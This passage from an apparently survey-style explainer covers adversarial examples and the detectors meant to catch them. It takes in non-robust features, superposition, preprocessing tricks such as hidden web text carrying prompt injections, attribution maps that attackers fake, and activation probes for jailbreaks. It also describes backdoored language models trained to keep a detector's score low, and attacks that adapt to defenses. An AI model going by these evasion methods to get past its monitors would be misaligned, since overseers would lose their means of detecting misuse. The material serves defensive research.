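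Suppose one feature averages 0.9, another averages 0.3, and an attacker can shift either by 0.5. The first falls to 0.4 and still points to the right class, but the second falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong one. A model that uses both features is more accurate on ordinary images than one that uses only the first, but an attacker can make part of its evidence favor the wrong class.

To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that looked mislabelled to people. For example, they altered an image of a dog slightly so that an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then put it in the new training set as a cat. They did this for every image, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

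In one version, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of the images was almost useless for predicting them. In the other, they replaced each class with a fixed alternative, such as "frog" for every dog. Anyone who learned from the visible content of that set would call ordinary dogs frogs and get every test image wrong. The new classifiers did much better than that:

| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
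|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong, chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong, fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifiers had evidently learned something true about dogs and cats from changes that people could hardly see. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

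This would also explain why an attack made for one model often works on another. Two models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so changing those features causes errors in both. A defender who uses a second model to check the first may therefore get the same wrong answer twice.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A model might rely so heavily on such a part that a slight change to it outweighs the rest of the animal in its classification.

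### Objections and a second kind of adversarial example

One objection is that the alterations may also have added faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. The traces are a less likely explanation in the version with fixed labels, where the visible content of each image points strongly to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues say the classifiers they trained on that version learned more from the non-robust features than from the visible content.

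That result depends on how the attack is made. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with fixed labels and two different limits on the alteration. With a limit on straight-line distance, the new classifier gave the true class for 33.2% of test images and the class suggested by the visible content for 27.3%. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so visible content had the stronger influence.

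Nakkiran also made adversarial examples that exploited flaws peculiar to one model and seemed to contain no useful features. The method searches for a change that fools one model but not a group of similar models. When the change to each pixel was limited, these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A classifier trained on these examples correctly classified only 2.5% of test images.

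In another of Nakkiran's tests, a network learned to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, a task with no subtle patterns. One in ten training labels was wrong. A simple classifier could have withstood very large changes to the images, but after the network had memorised the wrong labels, a tiny change to each pixel reversed almost all its answers. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

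Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing the flaws in individual models won't solve the problem.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit flaws peculiar to one model rather than patterns that similar models share. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model and checked whether each successful attack also changed the answers of four models trained the same way from different random starting points. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other models. At eight steps, 0.2% did. Flaws peculiar to one model therefore matter mainly for the smallest attacks, and larger attacks mostly use shared patterns.

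Researchers also disagree about whether a developer could remove the non-robust features from the data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. An ordinary classifier trained on these images became more robust. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a classifier labeled 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of three brightness steps, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. But at eight steps it labeled only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained model.

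*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes this gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the new classifier learned non-robust features from the rebuilt images, because a robust feature can be made up of fragile parts.

### Superposition

Other explanations concern how networks store what they have learned. In what researchers call superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and letting the features overlap. This works because only a few features are usually active at once, so they rarely interfere much with one another.

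An attacker can make overlapping features interfere with one another. Suppose the feature for "cat" overlaps slightly with 50 others, and fully activating any one of them adds 0.1 to "cat". An ordinary photograph of a truck activates two or three of them, and the network ignores the small effect. If an attacker activates all 50 by just 0.2 each, they add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to "cat", as if the picture contained a cat. Small changes add up as in the linear example, but here they are changes to features inside the network. The alteration looks like noise to a person because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

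Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They studied small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They also had to estimate it indirectly, from how well a second network could separate the overlapping features.

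The most direct evidence comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their small networks, the overlaps between features predicted almost exactly which changes an attack would make. When a network had enough room to store every class separately, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks also transferred more successfully between networks that arranged their features similarly, with success rates from 5% for unrelated arrangements to 98% for nearly identical ones.

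The researchers then tested image classifiers. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as they had predicted from the overlaps. When the classifier had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

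*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against superposition as the main cause. If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced the number of features by up to 60% in networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but as much as doubled it in networks that had to distinguish only two. Networks with plenty of spare capacity became more robust while storing more features. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition indirectly and used a different method from Gorton and Lewis, which may explain some of the disagreement.

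*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. In a small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But Elimadi had made the weak features one-thirtieth as strong as the others, so an attack could easily overwhelm them. The result shows that the two explanations can fit together, but not that they do in real classifiers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) cautions that a formula for attacking overlapping features doesn't by itself show that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

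### How many images a model would call a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider all possible images that a network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and measure how many independent ways those images can vary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Real photographs of any one class vary in only about 10 to 20 ways, depending on how this is measured, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060.

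The images that the network classifies as cats include a vast number that no person would call a cat, most of which look like random noise. They fill so much of the space of possible images that any photograph, including one of a truck, is close to one of them. An attacker only has to change the photograph slightly so that the network classifies it as a cat. The same is true of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The set of images it matched with a caption of random letters was about as varied as the sets it matched with real descriptions.

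Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had narrower classes. Even the most robust allowed about 250 kinds of variation. For a few of their narrowest classes, images generated from noise began to look like horses or dogs. These are correlations, so they don't show that narrowing the classes would make a network robust. The account explains why a wrong answer is always nearby but not which patterns lead to it, so it could be true alongside the others.

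The dispute over causes matters less to a person reviewing inputs than to someone building a robust model. On any of these accounts, a reviewer who sees only the altered photograph will correctly call it a truck and pass it. If the reviewer also sees the model's answer, "cat", they will notice the mistake immediately, but checking every answer this way means redoing the model's work by hand. It also doesn't help when people can't easily judge the right answer themselves, as with a computer program that may be malicious. A reviewer can't rely on an explanation of the model's decision either, since Ilyas and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation of a model that uses non-robust features won't make sense to people.

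### Differences that arise before the model computes anything

Software usually converts an input before the model receives it, and the reviewer may see only the original.

Image resizing, for example, can give a model a different picture from the one a person sees. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 12 million pixels, while many image models accept only 224 by 224, or 50,176. The crudest way to shrink the photograph is to keep one pixel for each position in the small version and discard the rest, so the model receives about one pixel in 240. An attacker who alters those pixels can control the whole small picture, while a person looking at the large one sees the original scene with some faint specks. Methods that average neighbouring pixels are harder to exploit because every pixel contributes to the result.

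Other conversions cause similar problems. A photograph's file may include a rotation setting that viewing software applies but the model's software ignores. An image with transparent areas may look different in two programs that put different backgrounds behind it.

In such cases the model may be correctly describing the picture it received, so making it more robust wouldn't help. A reviewer could catch the attack by looking at the converted image, which makes these attacks easier to expose than ones based on non-robust features, provided the operator keeps that image.

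Computers store each character of text as a number. Unicode, the standard list of these numbers, has more than 150,000 characters, and many of them look alike. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic letter "а" is number 1072, but in most fonts a reader can't tell them apart. A filter that searches for a forbidden word compares numbers, so it can miss the word if one letter has been replaced with a lookalike. Unicode also includes invisible characters, which the model may still receive.

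Lookalike letters and invisible characters may pass a validity check because they have legitimate uses. Russian text needs Cyrillic letters, and Persian and several Indian languages use invisible characters to control how neighbouring letters join. An operator who rejected every message containing these characters would turn away many honest users. A narrower rule, such as flagging words that mix alphabets, causes fewer false alarms but misses words written entirely in lookalike letters.

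Next, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled version may become three or four unrelated fragments. People read most misspelled words easily, but a model has to learn what each set of fragments means. Large models have been trained on enough misspellings to do this fairly well. A small model that screens messages for a larger one may not have been, and its tokeniser may also split the text differently. The screening model can then fail to flag a message that the larger model interprets correctly.

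Web pages and documents contain text that a reader never sees. The text may be the same colour as the background, too small to read or outside the visible area. It may also be in a description attached to an image, a comment in the page's code or the notes to a slide. A browser shows the finished page, but an AI assistant often receives text that software has extracted from the underlying file, including some of these hidden parts. A prompt injection in those parts reaches the assistant while the user sees an ordinary page.

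Websites use hidden text for closed menus and for image descriptions that software reads aloud to blind visitors, so finding it doesn't prove an attack. A defender can compare the extracted text with what appears on the screen, but must then decide which differences matter. The assistant can instead work from a screenshot of the page, which is closer to what the user sees. The attacker then can't use hidden text, but can try the image attacks.

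### Attacks that hide nothing

People and models read some malicious inputs the same way. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to process invoices, and an email says that a supplier has changed banks and gives the new account number. The message is polite, correctly spelled and fully visible, and real suppliers send similar emails when they change banks. If a criminal wrote this one, the assistant may send the next payment to the criminal, even though it read the message correctly, as a human reviewer would. Criminals used the same trick on human clerks long before companies had AI assistants.

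A detector that examines only the text can't reliably tell a fraudulent notice of new payment details from a genuine one. A criminal can copy a genuine notice and change only the account number, and an unfamiliar number doesn't show whose account it is. If the detector flags nine out of ten fraudulent notices of this kind, it will flag about nine out of ten genuine ones too. The difference is whether the sender has the authority to change the payment details, which a careful clerk would check by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

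Users often want the assistant to follow instructions in emails and documents, so it can't simply ignore them all. A user may ask it to carry out the tasks in a manager's email or fill in a form according to its printed directions. That request gives the text some authority, but probably not enough to cover a line asking for the customer list to be sent to an outside address. Even that line might be legitimate if the company has just hired an outside firm to do its mailings. The assistant would need to learn about the arrangement from another source, because it can't trust the email's description.

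Jailbreaks are often hard to detect because the user's intent is unclear. A nurse and a poisoner could use the same words to ask what dose of a common medicine is dangerous. The nurse might explain why they need the information, but the poisoner can give the same explanation. The developer has to choose one response for both, or find evidence about the user that isn't in the question.

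## Why explanations of a model's decision can hide an attack

A reviewer who can't recognise an attack from the input alone might recognise it by looking at how the model reached its answer. For image classifiers, developers often use an attribution map, a picture of which parts of an input contributed most to the model's decision. If a classifier labels a truck as a cat and the map highlights an empty patch of road, something has probably gone wrong. Several research groups therefore proposed using attribution maps to detect attacks. This works against attackers who try only to change the model's answer, but an attacker who knows how the software produces the map can often create an input that gets a wrong answer and a map that looks right.

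### How software draws an attribution map

Gradient saliency, one of the simplest methods, measures how much the model's answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 60% probability of showing a stop sign. The table shows how that probability changes when each of four pixels becomes brighter by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pixel | Change in probability | Value in the map |
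|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.002 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.003 | 0.3 |
| 3 | +0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each map value is the change in probability divided by the change in brightness, ignoring the sign. Pixel 2 is therefore the brightest point on the map, even though brightening it makes the model less confident. For an image x and a class c, the map is

m = |∂f_c(x)/∂x|

where f_c(x) is the probability that the model gives to the class. Software computes this for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the network.

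A gradient map shows how sensitive the model's answer is to each pixel, which isn't the same as why the model gave that answer. The weights of the simple stop-sign model in the previous section were all +0.02 or −0.02, so a map of the gradient's magnitude shows 0.02 at every pixel of every image. The attack reversed that model's answer, but the maps before and after would be identical.

In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image, so an edit that reverses the model's answer usually alters the attribution map computed from it too. An ordinary attack adds evidence for the wrong class wherever that is easiest, which may be far from the object a person would look at. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the example of a photograph of people in a boat, where the top 2% of pixels in the map include the people before the attack but not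 after it.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, reasoned that when a model gives a wrong answer, it must have relied on the wrong features, so its saliency map will be wrong too. They trained a second classifier to detect attacks from images and their maps. A live system doesn't have the original image's map for comparison, so a detector has to recognise an odd map on its own. *ML-LOO* (2019) does this by reducing the map to a few simple statistics, which distinguished adversarial examples from natural images in tests on three standard collections of small images.

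### Fooling the classifier and its explanation together

In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) asked whether an attacker could control the classifier's answer and the map explaining it at the same time. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the software that explains it. The attacker chooses a wrong class and a map, then looks for a small change to the image that produces both.

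The researchers attacked two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each, they used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, that the classifier had labelled correctly. They tested four explanation methods:

- Gradient saliency works as described above.
- CAM (class activation mapping) uses the activity in one of the network's last layers, weighted by how much each part of that layer counts towards the class.
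- Mask replaces parts of the image with noise and looks for a small region whose loss makes the model much less confident.
- RTS uses a separate network, trained to predict which parts of an image the classifier needs.

The attacks produced the chosen wrong class in at least 96% of cases for every combination of classifier and method, with an average confidence of at least 98%. The maps also stayed close to those of the original photographs. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area both maps highlight by the area at least one highlights, so two maps that each highlight 100 pixels and share 70 have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54. The average overlap was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS, while ordinary attacks on ResNet-50 gave only 0.21 with Mask and 0.29 with RTS.

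Even with an average above 0.5, some maps could still look wrong to a careful reviewer. Zhang and colleagues describe the maps as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but that is their own judgement of sample images, not the result of a test with reviewers.

They repeated the experiment on a competition-winning medical classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven disease categories. The average overlap was above 0.62 with all four methods. A doctor who checked that the model had relied on the lesion would have been reassured, even though the diagnosis was wrong. Even an accurate map is weak evidence here, because it shows only which part of the photograph the model used, and a correct diagnosis and a wrong one may both depend on the same patch of skin.

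A different kind of detector could still catch these inputs, even though their maps looked normal. Feature squeezing compares the model's outputs for an image and for a simplified copy of it. One version flagged 98.6% of the attacks built to fool Mask and 99.0% of those built to fool RTS, about the same as for ordinary attacks. But when the researchers designed the attacks to evade feature squeezing too, the detection rates fell to 16.5% and 3.4%, and the maps hardly changed.

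### The gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation can hide an attack because it describes only part of what drives a decision, a problem they call the prediction-interpretation gap. CAM uses the network's late layers but ignores how the answer responds to changes in the image. Mask measures that response but ignores the layers. To produce a normal-looking map, an attacker only has to keep the model's behaviour normal in the respect that the explanation covers.

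If this is right, an attacker should be able to choose the answer and the map independently. To test this, the researchers picked a wrong class at random and used a randomly placed rectangle or circle as the target map. The attacks on ResNet-50 produced the chosen class in at least 99% of cases. With CAM, the maps differed from the random shape by an average of 0.04 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the original map by 0.50. Gradient saliency was harder to control, with maps that differed from the random shape by 0.10 and from the original map by 0.16.

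In another version, the target map came from a photograph of an unrelated class. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer every time, with a map that closely resembled the target.

Some explanations have a closer mathematical link to the answer. Integrated gradients, a relative of gradient saliency, adds up the gradients along a path from a starting image to the actual one. The values in its map therefore sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. Take the original photograph x₀ as the starting image and the altered version x* as the end, and let Δmᵢ be the value for pixel i. Then

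f(x*) − f(x₀) = Σ Δmᵢ ≤ Σ |Δmᵢ|

A bigger change in the answer therefore requires bigger values in this map. If the probability of the wrong class rises from 0.02 to 0.98, the sizes of the values must add up to at least 0.96. But that total, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, is less than 0.00002 per pixel, which no reviewer would see. Zhang and colleagues accept that the limit may be too loose to stop an attack.

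*PASA* (2024), a later detector, uses integrated gradients because they are harder to fake than plain gradients, which can give similar maps for an attack and a legitimate input. Yet plain gradients resisted the attacks best of the four methods in the 2018 tests, so a method that resists one set of attacks may do worse against another.

### Checking with a second explanation

The gap can also help the defender. Each method covers a different part of the model's behaviour, so an image designed to fool one rarely fools another. The table shows how far the maps of altered images differed from the originals on ResNet-50, on the same scale from 0 to 1, with a column for each method used to draw the maps.

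| Attack built to fool | Gradient saliency | CAM | Mask | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and gradient saliency | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Classifier and CAM | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Classifier and Mask | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Classifier and RTS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Classifier only | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

An attack built to fool Mask produced a much odder map with RTS than an ordinary attack did. Attacks built to fool CAM carried over somewhat better, but still imperfectly.

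A defender could therefore run several explanation methods and check whether their maps conflict. But the maps often conflict for legitimate images too, so a conflict doesn't prove an attack. An attacker who knows which methods the defender uses could also try to fool them all at once. Zhang and colleagues raise both problems and leave them to later work.

The researchers had some success retraining RTS, the explanation software, on the attacks so that it would give different maps for an original image and its altered version. Its maps of the altered images were then easy to tell from its maps of the originals, while its maps of ordinary images hardly changed. But the researchers tried this on only one of the four methods, and they only compared maps with one another, which doesn't establish how many attacks a detector could catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

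### Reading a language model's activations

For language models, defenders can skip the picture and run a detector directly on the activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. This takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activations. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a company using the model over the internet usually doesn't have.

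*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a detector that needs no examples of attacks. As a model reads a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers. The detector records how much each number changes from one layer to the next and compares this with the changes for 200 harmless examples. The researchers expect an attack to disrupt the model's usual processing and so cause unusual jumps at some layer.

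For each layer, the score is

s = √( Σ ((δᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² )

where δᵢ is the change in number i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that change over the harmless examples. Suppose one number normally has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.1, and a prompt moves both by 1 from their averages. The first contributes 0.5 and the second contributes 10, so the score is √(0.25 + 100), or about 10. A small shift in a number that normally hardly varies can therefore trigger the detector.

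The detector combines the scores from all the layers and refuses the prompt if the total is too high. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 10% of harmless prompts. They tested it on four open models with between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters:

| Percentage of inputs flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: well-known role-play template | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
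| Jailbreak: nonsense text added to the request | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Jailbreak: softer role play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Harmful request without a jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Prompt injection: text in an email or coding question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt injection: code in a coding question | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts (jailbreak test) | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

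The detector also worked against backdoors. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of inputs with a trigger got past it, depending on the model. These averages leave out two of the 56 backdoored models, where about 77% got past. The researchers excluded them because the detector could barely distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones.

The false alarm rates are too high for most services, since even at the lowest rate a service would refuse about one harmless prompt in eight. The harmless examples also have to resemble the live traffic. A general set of instructions didn't work as a baseline for emails or coding questions, so a legitimate but new kind of request might set off the detector.

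The injected instructions were conspicuous too. Samples that Min and colleagues print carry a label addressing the assistant, and some include an order to ignore the user's question. Injected code stood out in an email but blended into a question about code, where the detector missed more than half of it on Llama-3. A polite, false notice of new bank details, like the one in the invoice example, would probably blend in even better.

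Among attackers who knew about the detector, the researchers tested only those who planted backdoors. These attackers trained the model to keep the detector's score low when the trigger appeared. With moderate pressure on the score, the detector still caught every triggered input. With the strongest pressure, it missed 76.5% of inputs with one type of trigger, compared with 16.5% and 4% for two other types. Min and colleagues left for future work any tests of jailbreaks and prompt injections designed to evade the detector, so its value against evasion attackers who know about it is unknown.

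*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) tested a wide range of other activation detectors against attackers who targeted them, and consistently found that the detectors weren't robust. The model could behave harmfully while its activations looked much like those for harmless inputs. This resembles the gap Zhang and colleagues found with images, because a detector that reads activations also captures only part of what determines the model's behaviour.

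### Probes in deployed systems

Some AI companies use probes like those described earlier for backdoors, but train them on activations from harmful and harmless examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged its readings over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly affects the average. The team's preferred probe, which uses the highest reading from any short stretch of text, missed 3% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts.

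The same probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. A Gemini model that read the text directly missed 21%. The rewriting model received no feedback from the probe, and an attacker with that feedback might evade the probe more often. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

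Some published probe results may look better than they should because the tests are easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that in many public test sets, a probe can tell harmful from harmless examples by the words alone. Wu and Wei built harder tests from pairs of requests that share nearly all their words, such as one about printing twenty-pound notes and one about printing stage money. To test jailbreaks, they put both requests inside the same jailbreak text, so that the probe had to respond to the request itself.

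Probes on larger models did better on these tests. Wu and Wei measured error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. The error in distinguishing true statements from false ones was about 0.15 × N^(−0.22) for a model with N billion parameters, so each doubling in size cut it by about 14%. This is encouraging for defenders, but the test examples were fixed in advance and nobody was trying to fool the probes.

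*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a probe to screen every exchange with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that reads the text, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries.

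Human testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 198,000 attempts, they found one jailbreak that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is much better evidence than a test on old attacks, because the testers could change their approach after each failure. However, the test covered a narrow set of topics, and the result is due to the whole system rather than the probe alone.

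A newer probe performs well over long sessions in which a model works as an agent. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of such sessions for *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). It caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in their test, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model that read the text. At that setting, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the test, but only 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions.

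Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had made against the unprotected model. Of all the attacker's attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, and only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so the researchers caution that the result measures how well the probe catches recorded attacks, not how well it would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

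## Detectors against attackers who know about them

An adaptive attacker knows that a model has a detector and looks for an input that fools both. Many published detectors that did well against attackers who ignored them have done badly against adaptive ones.

### What detectors measure

Some detectors are separate classifiers that the developer trains to tell attacks from ordinary inputs, using many examples of both. Such a detector may examine the input itself or, like the probes in the previous section, the activity inside the model it protects. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out that this kind of detector needs many attacks for training and may learn only the peculiarities of those attacks.

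Statistical detectors measure how far a new input lies from ordinary ones. One compares the activity the input produces in a network's last hidden layer with the activity produced by training pictures that have the same label. It flags the input if few of those pictures produce similar activity.

A statistical difference between attacks and originals can be an accident of the data. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector that had worked well on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The pixels around the edge of these images are almost always black, and ordinary attacks made them slightly lighter, which the detector picked up. The same measurement showed no difference between attacks and originals on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have no such border.

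A third approach is to run the model on several versions of the same input and compare the answers. Slightly blurring a photograph of a truck leaves the truck recognisable, but may disrupt an attacker's alteration that depends on exact pixel values. If the model's answer changes a lot after blurring, the detector flags the photograph.

### One detector step by step

Feature squeezing, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, works this way. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a truck so that the model labels it a cat. The detector makes a smoothed copy, in which each pixel takes the middle value of its neighbourhood, and runs the model on both. In this invented example, the model gives these probabilities:

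| | Truck | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photograph | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Smoothed copy | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The detector's score is the sum of the differences, here 1.78. In general,

s = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of class i for the input and its copy. The score is 0 if the model gives identical answers and 2 if it is certain of a different class each time.

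The operator doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, so the full detector makes several copies and uses the highest score. Smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels, while a copy with fewer colours removes small changes to many pixels. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate training examples scored above it. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector would flag the altered truck.

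In tests by Xu and colleagues, the detector caught 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate of 4.9%, and 98.2% on MNIST with a false alarm rate of 4.0%. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of attacks made with one of the oldest and simplest methods, but at least 98% of those made with several newer ones. They suspect this is because the older method makes larger changes, which survive when the detector simplifies the image.

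### The order of moves

The defender has to choose a detector before the attacker chooses an input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker may respond to the new version. A developer who patches a detector after each failed test and stops when one passes has tested the final version only against attacks designed for earlier versions.

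An attacker who knows about the detector needs an input that both fools the model and evades the detector. This is often only slightly harder than fooling the model alone, because an image has so many pixels that the attacker can meet both conditions by distributing the changes differently.

The stop-sign model from earlier multiplies 10,000 pixel values by weights of +0.02 or −0.02 and recognises a sign if the total is above zero. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total took one picture from +1 to −1. A detector could compute a second weighted sum of the same pixels, also using weights of +0.02 or −0.02. This sum is close to zero for ordinary pictures, and the detector raises an alarm if it is more than 0.4 away from zero. The detector's weights have the same sign as the model's for 7,500 pixels and the opposite sign for the other 2,500.

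The original attack moves the detector's sum by (7,500 − 2,500) × 0.0002 = 1, so the detector catches it. An attacker who knows the detector can change the 7,500 pixels less and the 2,500 pixels more:

| | Change to each of 7,500 pixels | Change to each of 2,500 pixels | Fall in model's score | Shift in detector's sum | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
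| Aims at both | 0.0067 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 1.15 |

The new attack fools the model just as thoroughly without changing the detector's sum. Its change to the image is only 15% larger, and no pixel changes by more than about five brightness steps out of 255, which few people would notice.

If r measures how closely the two sets of weights match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, avoiding any shift in the detector's sum multiplies the distance by

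1/√(1 − r²)

Here r is 0.5, so the factor is 1.15. It rises to 2.3 when r is 0.9 and to 7.1 when r is 0.99. The detector therefore becomes hard to evade only when it responds to nearly the same changes as the model. But such a detector would also respond to the ordinary differences between pictures that the model uses to classify them, so it would cause many false alarms. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models and detectors aren't simple sums.

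Having to evade a detector sometimes weakens an attack. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector for adversarial patches, conspicuous areas that an attacker adds to a scene to mislead a model. Patches designed to escape the detector were less effective at fooling the model, but they also got past several other detectors that the attack hadn't targeted.

### Feature squeezing against an informed attack

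*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested feature squeezing against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it worked. The attacks succeeded on every test image, about 100 from each of two image collections. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the altered images and the originals rose from 0.21 without the detector to 0.60 with it, which is still too small to see. The detector gave the altered images an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the originals, so it rated the altered images as slightly more normal.

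On MNIST the attack needed much larger changes, with an average distance of 4.76 instead of 1.38. He et al. call this distance very small, but Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice changes to these digits at about 3.8.

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST model with a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer would do, and on 24% to 44% when the attacker needed a particular one. Many of the altered digits looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When the researchers capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, at most 1% of attacks worked. But they reduced the changes to fit the cap only after the attack had finished, and an attacker who searched within the cap from the start would probably do better.

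They also tried making the detector unpredictable by varying how it simplified each image. This cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but the rate rose to about 47% when the attacker prepared for several possible variations at once. Feature squeezing therefore gives some protection to black-and-white digits, which lose little when software reduces their colours. It does much worse on photographs, as the tests by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section also showed.

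### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

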